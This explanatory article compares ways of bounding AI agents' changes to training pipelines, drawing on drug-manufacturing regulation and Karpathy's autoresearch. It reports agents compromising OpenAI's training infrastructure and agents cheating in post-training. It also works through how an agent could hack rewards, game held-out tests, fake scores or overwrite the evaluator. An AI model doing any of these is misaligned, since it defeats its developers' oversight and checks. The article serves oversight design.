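# Input-defined and outcome-defined bounds on changes to AI training pipelines

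## Two ways to bound changes to a training pipeline

A training pipeline is the data, code, settings and reward signals that together produce an AI model. For a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, the data are mostly text. Code feeds the text to a neural network in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on. The settings control the size of each adjustment, the length of training and the proportion of data from each source. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Changing any of these parts changes the resulting model, sometimes in unwanted ways.

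Engineers used to make nearly all changes to training pipelines themselves, but AI agents now do a growing share of this work. An agent here is a language model running in a loop, with permission to read files, edit code, launch jobs and inspect the results. A developer who cannot review every change an agent proposes can approve a set of changes in advance. Changes in this set, called a change envelope, may go ahead without further review.

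An input-defined bound limits what may change in a training pipeline, for example by setting a range for a parameter or listing the editable files or approved data sources. An outcome-defined bound limits the measured effect of a change, for example by setting a maximum rise in a capability score or a maximum fall in the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. No frontier AI laboratory appears to have published such bounds for changes that AI proposes, so evidence on how they would work has to come from related practice in AI research, regulation, medicine and mathematics.

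### What an agent proposes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling datasets), running them, and analysing the results. Agents can take part in all four. For example, an agent making a small proposal might read the logs of the last training run and find that the model stopped improving early. It edits one line of a settings file so that each adjustment to the weights is larger, trains a small trial model, compares the trial's test scores with the old ones, and submits the edited line with the comparison. The gate is the check that accepts or rejects the edit. It can be a person, a script, or a script that passes doubtful cases to a person. The baseline is the earlier model or pipeline with which the gate compares the changed one.

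A proposal that reaches the gate can be more like a small research project than a one-line change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the "contribution" as its unit, meaning a piece of work for which some person or team is accountable. A new training recipe or an added dataset counts as one contribution, even if it consists of hundreds of separate code edits or hundreds of agents running at once.

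### Why people cannot read everything

The fullest public figures on agent work inside a laboratory come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown considerably.

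The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, not research output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 workdays equal 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight-hour human day, summed over agents that run side by side. An agent can spend hours of that time on something useless.

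OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of the time at complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The heaviest users ran up costs of as much as $23,000 a day. So the agents produce a lot of work of very uneven quality, which makes it hard to decide what to approve.

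Anthropic's figures also support this. Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Lines of code are a fair measure of how much a reviewer has to read, though a poor measure of research progress.

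Chan and colleagues define oversight demand as how much oversight the research process needs, and the oversight gap as the difference between that and the oversight people actually achieve. Automated researchers raise the demand by producing more experiments, code and decisions per hour. They can also reduce the oversight people achieve, because engineers who no longer work on a system directly lose the detailed knowledge that let them spot errors.

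Some evidence that this is happening comes from public software projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined code submissions in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Among submissions with no detected AI use, the share that received a formal human review held steady at about 80%. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on submissions without detected AI use, and 36% as many on submissions with it. Reviewers may well be working as hard as before and spreading the same attention over more lines. Comments are only a proxy for understanding, and these projects' habits differ from those of a private laboratory, but a formal review appears to involve less scrutiny of each line than it did.

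Chan and colleagues also list ways automation might shrink the gap. Agents leave logs of nearly everything they do, developers can monitor them continuously in a way no employee would tolerate, and time saved on coding could go into oversight. People also remain closely involved for now. At OpenAI, over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours took at least one human intervention. But an intervention is weak evidence that the person understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a researcher can tell an agent to try again merely because the result looked wrong.

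Their own remedy is to audit a sample of contributions and make the responsible people explain them without AI help. A change envelope instead saves effort by having people think carefully once about a whole set of possible changes. The gate then applies their decision to every change agents submit, so the approach depends on how well people defined the set.

### The two bounds in symbols

A configuration *c* consists of all the pipeline's settings, code and data sources, along with its reward function. Training with *c* produces a model, *M*(*c*). The baseline configuration is *c*₀, and its model is *M*(*c*₀).

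For an input-defined bound, the developer chooses an approved set of configurations, *A*, and the gate accepts a change when

*c* ∈ *A*.

For an outcome-defined bound, the developer chooses some tests, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, each of which gives a model a score, and a tolerance *t*ᵢ for each test. The gate accepts a change when, for every test *i*,

|*s*ᵢ(*M*(*c*)) − *s*ᵢ(*M*(*c*₀))| ≤ *t*ᵢ.

In practice, most tolerances limit change in only one direction. For example, a developer worried about hazardous knowledge will cap how much a model's score on a test of that knowledge can rise, but let it fall by any amount.

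The outcome-defined bound also picks out a set *B* of configurations, those whose models would pass. Reading *c* is enough to determine whether it belongs to *A*, but determining whether it belongs to *B* generally requires training the model and testing it.

Let *H* be the set of configurations that produce harmful models. A developer would like to exclude this set, but no one has a list of its members. A false acceptance is a harmful change that the gate lets through, so it lies in both *H* and the set the gate uses. A false rejection is a harmless or useful change that the gate blocks. Neither *A* nor *B* is defined using *H*. The approved set reflects somebody's belief about which settings are safe, and the tests cover whatever behaviour somebody thought to measure.

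This often matters little with older technologies, because the link between inputs and harm is understood well enough. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, compare AI with aviation, rail and nuclear power, where engineers design to a precise specification and can trace how a component might fail. By contrast, developers of large models discover what a model can do after training it. Anyone drawing up *A* must therefore predict what a setting will do without a theory to base the prediction on. Outcome-defined bounds rely on a baseline for the same reason. Without a specification to meet, the claim a developer can support is that the new model is no worse than the old one. That claim is only as reassuring as the old model was, and Lee and colleagues note that the system used for comparison has often never been certified.

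### Before training and after it

An input check can run in seconds, before training starts. An outcome check needs a trained model, so it cannot prevent harm done during training, and it can find a flaw only after the developer has used the computing power for training. Removing that flaw can mean training the model again.

A model can cause harm during training, before it is released. In reinforcement learning it may run commands on real computers, usually inside containers, which are meant to keep those commands from affecting anything outside. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it uses for training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. If a model breaks out of its container during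 training, a tolerance on the finished model's scores is applied too late to prevent the harm. Restrictions on what the training run can reach apply from the start, and an input-defined bound can put the files that contain those restrictions off limits to the agent.

Developers can shorten the delay by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and stopping a run that is going wrong. They can also try the change on a small model first, although they then have to predict the large model's behaviour from the result. Since the July episode, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These measures all make the outcome check earlier, but some training always has to come before it.

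The input check is fast, but it can miss changes in the data. A gate that compares a data source with an approved list confirms only the source's name, and the data under that name may have changed since the approval.

### Five proposed changes

An invented example shows how the two bounds differ. A developer has a baseline model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a test set, and writes an envelope (a set of bounds) for an agent that tunes the pipeline. On the input side, the learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment to the weights, must stay between 0.00001 and 0.00003, and data must come from approved sources. The agent may edit only two files, one for training settings and one for the data mix. The reward function is in a third file. On the outcome side, a hazardous-capability score may rise by at most 2 points, and the refusal rate for harmful requests may fall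 by at most 1 percentage point.

The agent submits five changes.

| Change | Effect | Input-defined bound | Outcome-defined bound | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Learning rate of 2.8e-5 | No ill effect | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B. Learning rate of 4e-5 | No ill effect | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| C. New mix of permitted data | Hazardous score rises 4 points | Accept | Reject | Reject |
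| D. Rewritten reward function | All scores in range | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| E. New data from an approved source | Alters behaviour that no test covers | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Change A is the kind of change envelopes are meant to let through without review. Change B is a false rejection under the input-defined bound, because the developer set the ceiling at 3e-5 out of caution or habit when 4e-5 would have been fine. How much this matters depends on what happens to rejected changes. If the change goes to a human reviewer, it takes some of that person's time. If it is discarded, the developer loses an improvement and never learns of it.

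The input-defined bound wrongly permits C, which is the dangerous kind of failure. Every source was on the list, but the agent raised the share of, say, advanced microbiology papers, and the combination taught the model something the developer hadn't considered when approving each source. The developer can fix this case by capping the proportions, but would still rely on the outcome check to catch the next unforeseen combination. That check did catch C, but only after the training run.

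D is the hardest to judge. The rewritten reward function might fix a real bug, or it might reward a coding model for any program that passes its tests. In the second case, the model can learn to recognise the tests and print the expected answers. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose, and a developer who measures only hazardous knowledge and refusals would not detect it. The outcome-defined bound therefore allows both the bug fix and the harmful rewrite, while the input-defined bound rules out both. Telling them apart requires reading the new function or testing for this kind of cheating.

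E passes both checks, so requiring both would not catch it. Perhaps the approved supplier delivered a new batch of customer-service transcripts, and training on it made the model more willing to agree with users who are mistaken. This would be unintended behavioural drift. Behavioural drift is any change in a model's behaviour from its baseline, whether or not anyone intended it. The developer could write a test for flattery, but only after someone realises that flattery is the problem. A standing envelope also needs a trigger, which is a condition that requires a new assessment when met. If a new batch from an existing supplier were a trigger, someone would have reviewed E before training began.

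Whether the outcome column can be trusted depends partly on who has access to the tests. If the agent can read the hazardous-capability questions, it can find changes that lower the score on those questions without removing the underlying knowledge. The developer needs a held-out test whose material is kept out of training and away from whoever proposes the change.

The other is noise. Suppose the developer measures refusals on a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests for the baseline and a separate sample of 1,000 for the new model. If both models' true refusal rate is 95%, the measured rate will still fall by more than 1 point about one time in seven by chance, and the gate will block a harmless change. If the new model's true rate has dropped to 93%, double the permitted fall, the measured fall will stay within the tolerance a little less than one time in five, and the gate will let the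 change through. With 10,000 requests per sample, each error happens less than one time in 500. A tolerance of 1 point therefore means little unless the developer also states the sample size. Even then, an agent that can resubmit the same bad change, tested on a new sample each time, will eventually pass by chance.

### Design standards and performance standards

Regulators have long distinguished design standards from performance standards. A design standard specifies exactly how a firm must comply, such as which valve to use or how thick the steel must be. A performance standard specifies the outcome and lets the firm choose the means. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces performance standards back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid, by whatever method. An input-defined bound resembles a design standard,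 and an outcome-defined bound resembles a performance standard. However, a design standard usually prescribes one way of doing things, whereas an approved set can leave an agent thousands of options.

The article grew out of a 2002 workshop with officials from a dozen American agencies, and its examples apply well to training pipelines. A rule on plants beside railway track can require that they not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. Both versions are performance standards. The three-foot version is easy to enforce, but it is only indirectly tied to the fires and collisions it is meant to prevent. A 2-point limit on a hazardous-capability score is likewise a performance standard that is easy to enforce but only indirectly tied to the harm it is meant to prevent.

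Workshop participants thought of the two kinds of standard as ends of a spectrum, with most real rules somewhere in between. American rules for passenger trains require parts of each car to be designed to absorb some of the impact of a crash, and also set how much of the impact the cars must absorb in crash tests. These rules correspond to the last column of the table. Other rules contain an equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the prescribed design if it can show comparable performance. An equivalency clause in the invented envelope would allow B, the harmless learning rate, but it would also allow D, the rewritten reward function, based on tests that were not designed to examine it.

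According to the workshop, performance standards work best where a regulator can measure actual performance, as with a continuous monitor on a smokestack. Rare catastrophes can't be measured until it is too late, so firms have to rely on predictions, and one participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion" by firms that interpret their own predictive models too favorably. The participants thought design standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. Neither condition fits frontier AI well, because the gravest harms that developers fear are rare and no training recipe has the record of a proven railway-car design. Several participants nevertheless considered performance standards better in the vast majority of situations. Coglianese and colleagues searched the academic literature, asked colleagues and wrote to an international mailing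 list for any systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives, and found none.

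## Drug manufacturing: one process bounded in three ways

Drug regulators have written both kinds of bound for the same manufacturing process. In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines, adopted guideline Q12. It covers changes to how a company makes a medicine after regulators have approved it. One of its worked examples bounds a single step, mixing powders before pressing them into tablets, in three ways.

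The guideline responds to slow approvals, a problem familiar to people who review changes from AI agents. If a company wants to replace a blender or improve a laboratory test, every country where the medicine is sold may need to approve the change. Zavialov, Thomas and colleagues (2020) write in *ICH Q12* that even a simple change could take more than five years to clear worldwide. In their example, a laboratory wants to use one efficient testing method for products containing 20 active ingredients and sold in 176 countries. The change would need 6,364 licences and take ten years or more. Companies sometimes abandon improvements that would make a medicine's quality more reliable because the approvals cost more than the improvements seem to be worth.

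### Established conditions

A company that wants to sell a medicine submits a dossier describing how it makes and tests the product. ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019) divides the dossier into established conditions and supportive information. Established conditions are "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality", and the company must report any change to them to the regulator. They can be inputs, such as a temperature, or outputs, such as the result of a test during manufacture. The company can change supportive information without reporting it, but must still assess and document the change internally, and inspectors may look at the records.

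Each established condition also has a reporting category, which depends on how much a change to it could harm quality. The riskiest changes need prior approval, which the regulator gives only after reviewing the evidence. Moderate-risk changes need only a notification, usually followed by a short waiting period. The company can report low-risk changes to the regulator when it makes them, or afterwards in an annual report.

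Many established conditions are ranges. A company can operate anywhere within an approved range without reporting it, so the range works as an input-defined bound. The reporting category applies when the company wants to change the range itself. The gate in the earlier invented example could only accept or reject a change, whereas reporting categories match the amount of review to the risk.

### The blending example

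In the blending step, the active ingredient tumbles in a container with several inactive powders, called excipients. The mixture should be even so that every tablet contains the same dose. To measure evenness, the company measures the drug content of samples from the blend and divides the standard deviation by the mean. The result is the relative standard deviation (RSD), which here must stay below 5%.

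ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12 Annexes* (2019) gives the bounds a company might propose under three approaches. In the minimal parameter-based approach, the company knows little about how the inputs affect the blend. In the enhanced parameter-based approach, it has studied those effects in detail. In the performance-based approach, it has also installed an instrument that measures the blend while the mixer runs. The category in each cell applies to changing that entry.

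| Element | Minimal | Enhanced | Performance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of active ingredient | 20–50 µm; widen: prior approval; tighten: low | 5–200 µm; widen: moderate; tighten: low | 5–200 µm; widen: moderate; tighten: low |
| Moisture of active ingredient | Below 1.0%; moderate | Not binding | Not binding |
| Excipient specifications | Pharmacopoeia standard | Pharmacopoeia standard | Pharmacopoeia standard |
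| Operating principle | Diffusion mixing; prior approval | Diffusion mixing; prior approval | Diffusion mixing; prior approval |
| Equipment type | V-blender; moderate | V-blender; low | Not binding |
| Scale | 200 kg; increase over tenfold: moderate | 200 kg; increase over tenfold: low | 200–600 kg; increase over tenfold: low |
| Blend speed | 20 rpm; moderate | 10–20 rpm; moderate | Not binding (typically 15 rpm) |
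| Blend time | 20 minutes; moderate | 15–25 minutes; moderate | Not binding (typically 20 minutes) |
| Method of measuring evenness | Liquid chromatography; moderate | Not tested | Online near-infrared analyser; prior approval |
| Limit on unevenness | Below 5% RSD; moderate | Not tested | Below 5% RSD; moderate |

The particle-size row shows most clearly how knowing more about the process loosens the bounds. Under the minimal approach, the company has studied only sizes from 20 to 50 micrometres and can't rule out that finer or coarser powder would mix badly or change how the tablet dissolves, so any widening of the range needs prior approval. Under the enhanced approach, it has run experiments from 5 to 200 micrometres and found that the powder mixed adequately throughout that range and that particle size did not affect dissolution. The permitted range is therefore six and a half times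 as wide, and going beyond it needs only a moderate notification.

The limit on moisture is removed once experiments show that moisture doesn't affect flow or evenness within the ranges explored. Until then the limit is binding, though a change counts as only a moderate risk because a powered feeder in the tablet press compensates for powder that flows poorly. Under every approach, the excipients must meet the official pharmacopoeia standards, and changing the operating principle, diffusion mixing, needs prior approval. The type of blender matters less, because a company using the enhanced approach has compared several types that work on the same principle and found no significant difference. With that company's knowledge of the process, a large increase in batch size also falls into a lower reporting category.

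Speed and time are single fixed values under the minimal approach, because the company has hardly studied any others. Changing them is still only a moderate risk, since the laboratory test would probably detect a badly mixed batch. Under the enhanced approach, the company gets a range for each and stops testing the blend at this step, relying on what it learned about mixing during development.

Under the performance-based approach, the analyser shines near-infrared light on the powder and uses the reflected light to estimate how evenly the drug has spread. Its readings feed back to the blender's controls. Equipment type, blend speed and blend time, which were binding under the enhanced approach, are not binding here. The company still lists its usual speed and time, but only as supportive information.

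All ten rows are binding under the minimal approach, seven under the enhanced approach and six under the performance-based one. The performance-based approach still restricts particle size, excipients, operating principle and scale, so it isn't purely outcome-defined. ICH gives no separate reason for keeping the particle-size range, but an analyser that measures mixing can't show how a tablet made from much coarser powder would dissolve. The minimal approach requires both kinds of bound, as in the last column of the earlier table of five changes, and the enhanced approach is purely input-defined at this step.

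The measuring method also becomes harder to change. Replacing the laboratory test used in the minimal approach needs a moderate notification, but replacing the near-infrared analyser needs prior approval. The reason given in a second ICH example, on growing the cells that produce an antibody, also applies here. In that example, the company uses an in-line test to measure a sugar attached to the antibody and no longer tests for it in the final specification, so no later test would catch an in-line error.

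The cell-culture example also includes a test for microbial contamination. Under all three approaches, the test is binding and changing it requires prior approval. Contamination at that stage is severe enough to need its own check, however well the company understands temperature and nutrients.

### What a company must show

To move from the minimal to the enhanced approach, a company has to link each input to the qualities that matter in the product. It varies the inputs over a wider range than it expects to use and measures the result. It must also test how inputs act together, because ranges that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

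A blending example with invented numbers shows this. Suppose mixing depends only on the total number of turns, which is speed times duration. Fewer than 200 turns leave the powder unmixed, and more than 450 make it start to separate again. The usual setting is 15 rpm for 20 minutes, or 300 turns. An engineer first holds the time at 20 minutes and tries speeds from 10 to 20 rpm, which gives 200 to 400 turns. The engineer then holds the speed at 15 rpm and tries times from 15 to 25 minutes, which gives 225 to 375 turns. All of these batches pass.

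The engineer might now approve 10–20 rpm and 15–25 minutes as two separate ranges. But 10 rpm for 15 minutes gives only 150 turns, and 20 rpm for 25 minutes gives 500. Both batches fail with each setting inside its range. The real condition, with speed *v* and time *t*, is

200 ≤ *v* × *t* ≤ 450,

and no test of one setting at a time would reveal it.

Drug regulators call a region that takes account of such combinations a design space. According to EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, working inside an approved design space doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it normally requires a regulatory procedure. The ranges of 10–20 rpm and 15–25 minutes in the ICH table form a design space, so the company would have shown that the combinations within them work.

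A company can keep separate ranges if it makes them small enough. In the invented case, 12–18 rpm and 17–25 minutes would always give between 204 and 450 turns. But these ranges also exclude 20 rpm for 15 minutes, which gives an acceptable 300 turns. PharmTech's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* notes that describing a design space by separate ranges usually excludes some workable settings, which are false rejections. A company can instead bound the combination directly. Pfizer treated the number of blending revolutions as a critical parameter for one of its tablets, as Langer, Cohen and colleagues report in *Case Study* (2020).

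Training settings interact too. A learning rate that works well with large batches of data can make training unstable with small ones, and data sources that are harmless individually can together teach a model something hazardous, as change C did in the earlier example. With ten settings, testing a high and a low value of each separately takes 20 training runs besides the baseline, but testing every combination of high and low takes 1,024. Statisticians can greatly reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. A drug company can often use chemistry to justify that assumption, but an AI developer would usually have to guess whether it holds.

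The performance-based approach builds on the enhanced studies, which ICH assumes the company has already done. The company must also monitor every parameter and material property that could affect quality, keep the equipment qualified for its purpose, and manage the risk of analyser error for as long as it uses the analyser. It needs evidence that the analyser measures the right thing before it can rely on a reading in place of a fixed speed.

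### Ten years of paperwork, and what it saved

The ICH examples are invented, so they give no evidence about how well the bounds work. Pfizer's experience is more informative. The company proposed established conditions for a lung-cancer drug in a pilot programme run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approved them in November 2019. According to Langer and colleagues, this freed Pfizer from having to report changes to 112 parameters. Of these, 65 concerned laboratory methods, 42 the production of the active ingredient and five the making of the tablets. For laboratory methods, the number of possible changes needing prior approval or a moderate notification fell from 172 to 100.

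Pfizer released a production parameter only if varying it widely had no effect on any critical quality attribute and revealed no point where the process began to fail. The company also won lighter review for eight parameters that did affect quality. It argued that later tests would detect a problem and that it could reprocess the faulty material. An AI developer can likewise discard a bad model, provided the model did no harm during training.

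GSK took part in the same pilot with a purification step for an antibody. *A Vision for ICH Q12*, from ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, reports that GSK cut 21 registered criteria to seven established conditions. When GSK lacked the data to judge a parameter that might have a slight effect, it kept the parameter binding until it knew more. Citeline's *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight* reports that most companies that used Q12 tools in FDA applications got lighter oversight of later changes, and that Sandoz cut the established conditions in one application by 19%.

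These results measure reports avoided, not whether quality held up. They are also little evidence about the performance-based approach to manufacturing, because most of the companies ISPE discusses used the enhanced one. Pfizer did take a performance-based approach to its laboratory methods. It can change many operating details freely, but needs prior approval to change a method's basic principle or the accuracy it must achieve.

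Outside Japan, few companies have used established conditions. Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles*, collected replies from 60 members of the Japanese manufacturers' association about applications from November 2019 to spring 2024. Established conditions appeared in five of about 85 new drug applications in the United States, three of 107 in the EU and 64 of 191 in Japan, where a similar system had existed since 2005. More than 70% of new drugs approved in Japan since 2021 were developed using at least elements of the systematic methods that Q12 builds on, so a shortage of process knowledge can't fully explain the low use. Companies said that nobody required them to define established conditions, that the benefit was unclear, and that an unfamiliar proposal might delay the drug's approval.

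Industry had already raised some of these worries about the draft. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline Q12* (2019) records companies' objection that older products would need new development studies. An industry consortium also objected to "implicit" established conditions, which regulators could derive from regional rules and might later use to override what a company had agreed. ICH dropped that category. Trade associations criticized a clause acknowledging that parts of Q12 conflicted with the law in some regions. ICH removed that clause too, although the legal conflict remained.

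In Europe it still limits what a company can gain. A company using Q12 lists its established conditions and proposed reporting categories in a product lifecycle management document. EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026) makes this document optional and puts the EU's own classification of changes above any category the company proposes. A company can therefore do the experiments and write the document and still not get the lighter review it hoped for.

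Regulators also had difficulties. FDA staff found that companies' proposals were often more complex than the examples in Q12, and that companies used different terms for similar ideas. Citeline's *Why ‘Established Conditions’ CMC Approach Could Generate More Supporting Information, Not Less* reports an early concern that the system would create new paperwork. Approving changes in advance moves much of the review to the start, which is worthwhile only if enough changes follow. AI agents propose changes far more often than drug companies do, so the early review would more likely be worthwhile for an AI developer.

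### A known target and a trusted instrument

An outcome-defined bound works for the blend partly because the company knows what a good blend is. Clinical trials have tested the medicine at a stated dose, and the mixing step only has to reproduce that dose in every tablet. Under ICH guidelines, a company can also agree a protocol for a specific future change, with tests and pass marks set in advance. The FDA now allows similar protocols for some AI medical devices. But ICH excludes any change that would need new evidence of safety or efficacy, such as a clinical study, because passing the laboratory tests would no longer be enough to show that the medicine is good.

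The bound also works because the company has reason to trust the analyser, though its readings can become misleading without anyone intending it. If it measures only the powder near its window, the feedback system will adjust the blender until that powder appears evenly mixed, even if the rest of the container isn't. Language models pose a further problem that powder doesn't, because a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

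Some training changes meet both conditions. If an agent rewrites code to make training faster without altering the result, the developer can compare the new weights with the old ones, allowing for rounding. For many other changes, the developer has only a good instrument. A developer can measure precisely how well a model predicts unseen text, but better prediction doesn't make a model safe. Refusal rates and hazardous-capability scores are closer to what the developer cares about, but nobody has run the equivalent of a clinical trial to establish how much harm follows from a one-point change in either.

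For changes that could affect safety, then, most developers would have to start in the minimal column, with narrow ranges, many binding inputs, and outcome tests. They could widen the ranges for particular settings after testing those settings in combination. The reward function resembles the mixer's operating principle, which a company can't change without prior approval, however much it knows. The code that runs the safety tests should be treated like the near-infrared analyser, because the more freedom an agent has elsewhere in the pipeline, the more it matters that those tests are right.

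## Autoresearch: one editable file and one score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent work overnight on improving the training of a language model. The agent may edit one file, and an edit is kept if it improves one number. Karpathy chose this design for speed and simplicity, not safety, and the model is far too weak to be dangerous. But the agent's edits go into a real training pipeline without human review, so the project is a small example of a change envelope.

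Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, the guide that accompanies the code, that three files matter. The file prepare.py, which nobody edits, downloads the training text and contains the code that scores a model. The agent may change anything in train.py, which contains the model's architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the training loop. A person writes plain-English instructions for the agent in program.md.

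The agent edits train.py and starts a run. Training stops after five minutes, whatever the edit, and the program prints the model's score on validation text, which the model doesn't train on. If the score beats the best so far, the agent saves the edit and the new file becomes the baseline. Otherwise it restores the old file. If the run crashes, the agent tries a few fixes before giving up on the idea. The agent repeats this process, running about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night.

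### Bits per byte

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The score depends on the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave to each token that did come next. For a validation text of *B* bytes,

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the tokens. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

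Dividing the loss by the number of bytes makes the score independent of how the text is split into tokens. Suppose the five-letter word "thing" is a single token and a model gives it a probability of 1/32. The loss is 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If the word is instead split into two tokens with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/4, the total is still 5 bits, but the average loss per token falls from 5 bits to 2.5.

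In one overnight session, the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. An ideal compression program would shrink a million bytes of the validation text to about 125,000 bytes using the original model and 121,000 using the improved one.

### Edits tried and kept

A chart reproduced in Garry Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* shows that the agent tried 83 edits and kept 15. On a larger eight-GPU setup, it tried 276 and kept 29. The best-known result came from a two-day run. Fortune reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model 11% faster to train.

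That larger model belongs to *nanochat*, Karpathy's project for training small chat models cheaply. His notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* track how long training takes to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A private version of autoresearch found the changes on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Most of the kept edits named in Tan's chart adjust numbers already in the code. The agent halved the batch size (the amount of text in each batch) and doubled one of the learning rates. A list of settings with a range for each could have permitted these edits, but some of the ranges would have needed to be wide. The agent raised one constant, used to encode the positions of words, from 10,000 to 50,000, and a cautious engineer might not have allowed a fivefold change.

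A list would also have left out anything its author had overlooked. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a session in which the agent found that Karpathy's well-tuned code applied no regularisation (a standard restraint on the size of weights) to one part of the model. Karpathy later reported that a second round had cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through new architectural code. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another project.

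### What the file boundary controls

A file boundary limits where the agent can make changes, but not what those changes do. Because the architecture, optimiser and training loop are all in train.py, an edit there can alter almost anything about the model. For example, a language model should predict each token only from the tokens before it, so a few lines of the architecture, called the causal mask, hide the later ones. An edit that broke the mask would be within the agent's file, but it would give the model access to the token it was supposed to predict, and the score would improve enormously.

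Code in an editable file can also access other files when it runs. It could train the model on the validation text or overwrite prepare.py.

In the original design, the agent could also edit prepare.py directly, because the boundary is only an instruction, with no technical lock. Karpathy advises users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, presumably meaning the prompts for a person to approve each action.

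The agent can also edit part of the gate. A commentary on the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, explains that prepare.py sets the time limit and defines the scoring function, but train.py stops the run, calls the function and prints the result. An agent could therefore remove the time limit or print a false score without changing prepare.py. The commentary concludes that a written instruction was enough for this setup with Claude. But legitimate improvements were easy to find here, and agents with more freedom have cheated when post-training models.

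A proper lock would require running train.py in a container without access to the validation text. A separate program would stop the run at the time limit, load the trained model and score it. Even then, a broken causal mask could falsely improve the score by letting the model see later tokens, because the scoring program has to run the architecture the agent wrote. The program could prevent this by supplying the text one token at a time, but that is much slower.

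In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) enforce a narrower boundary in software. Depending on the task, their agents submit only a method for selecting training data, a reward function or an order for the data. A separate program checks each submission and runs it with a fixed model, training budget and evaluator. This gives the agents no legitimate way to rewrite the training loop, but it also prevents them from discovering a better optimiser.

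### Why nobody may edit the evaluator

An outcome-defined bound compares two scores, so the same test has to produce both. Autoresearch accepts a configuration *c* when

*s*(*M*(*c*)) < *s*(*M*(*c*\*)),

where *c*\* is the best configuration so far and *s* is the score in bits per byte. An agent that can edit *s* can satisfy this inequality with any model at all. The rule against editing prepare.py is an input-defined bound, and without it the outcome-defined bound restricts nothing.

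Changing the test can mislead people even when nobody is cheating. When Karpathy gave nanochat a new dataset in March, its score fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte. He warned that the two figures were not comparable, because the validation text had changed along with the training text. The time to match GPT-2 also fell, so the new data helped, but the change in score doesn't measure how much. The apparent gain of 0.028 was as large as the agent's whole gain in the overnight session. The frozen part of a pipeline must therefore include the test data and settings as well as the scoring code.

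### One score and many attempts

Bits per byte is an average, so it can improve even when the model gets worse on rare kinds of text. Suppose 1% of the validation text is in Welsh, and an edit makes the model 10% worse at Welsh but 0.2% better at everything else. If the model was equally good at both before the edit, its overall score improves and the edit passes the gate. The score also doesn't directly measure how a model responds to a harmful request or a mistaken user.

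The five-minute limit narrows the test further. According to adlrocha, halving the batch size gave the largest single gain in the overnight session. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that doubling the batch size improved training for a 26-layer nanochat model. Both results can be right because the best batch size depends on the model and the length of training. An edit that passes a short test on a small model may still be wrong for the model the developer cares about.

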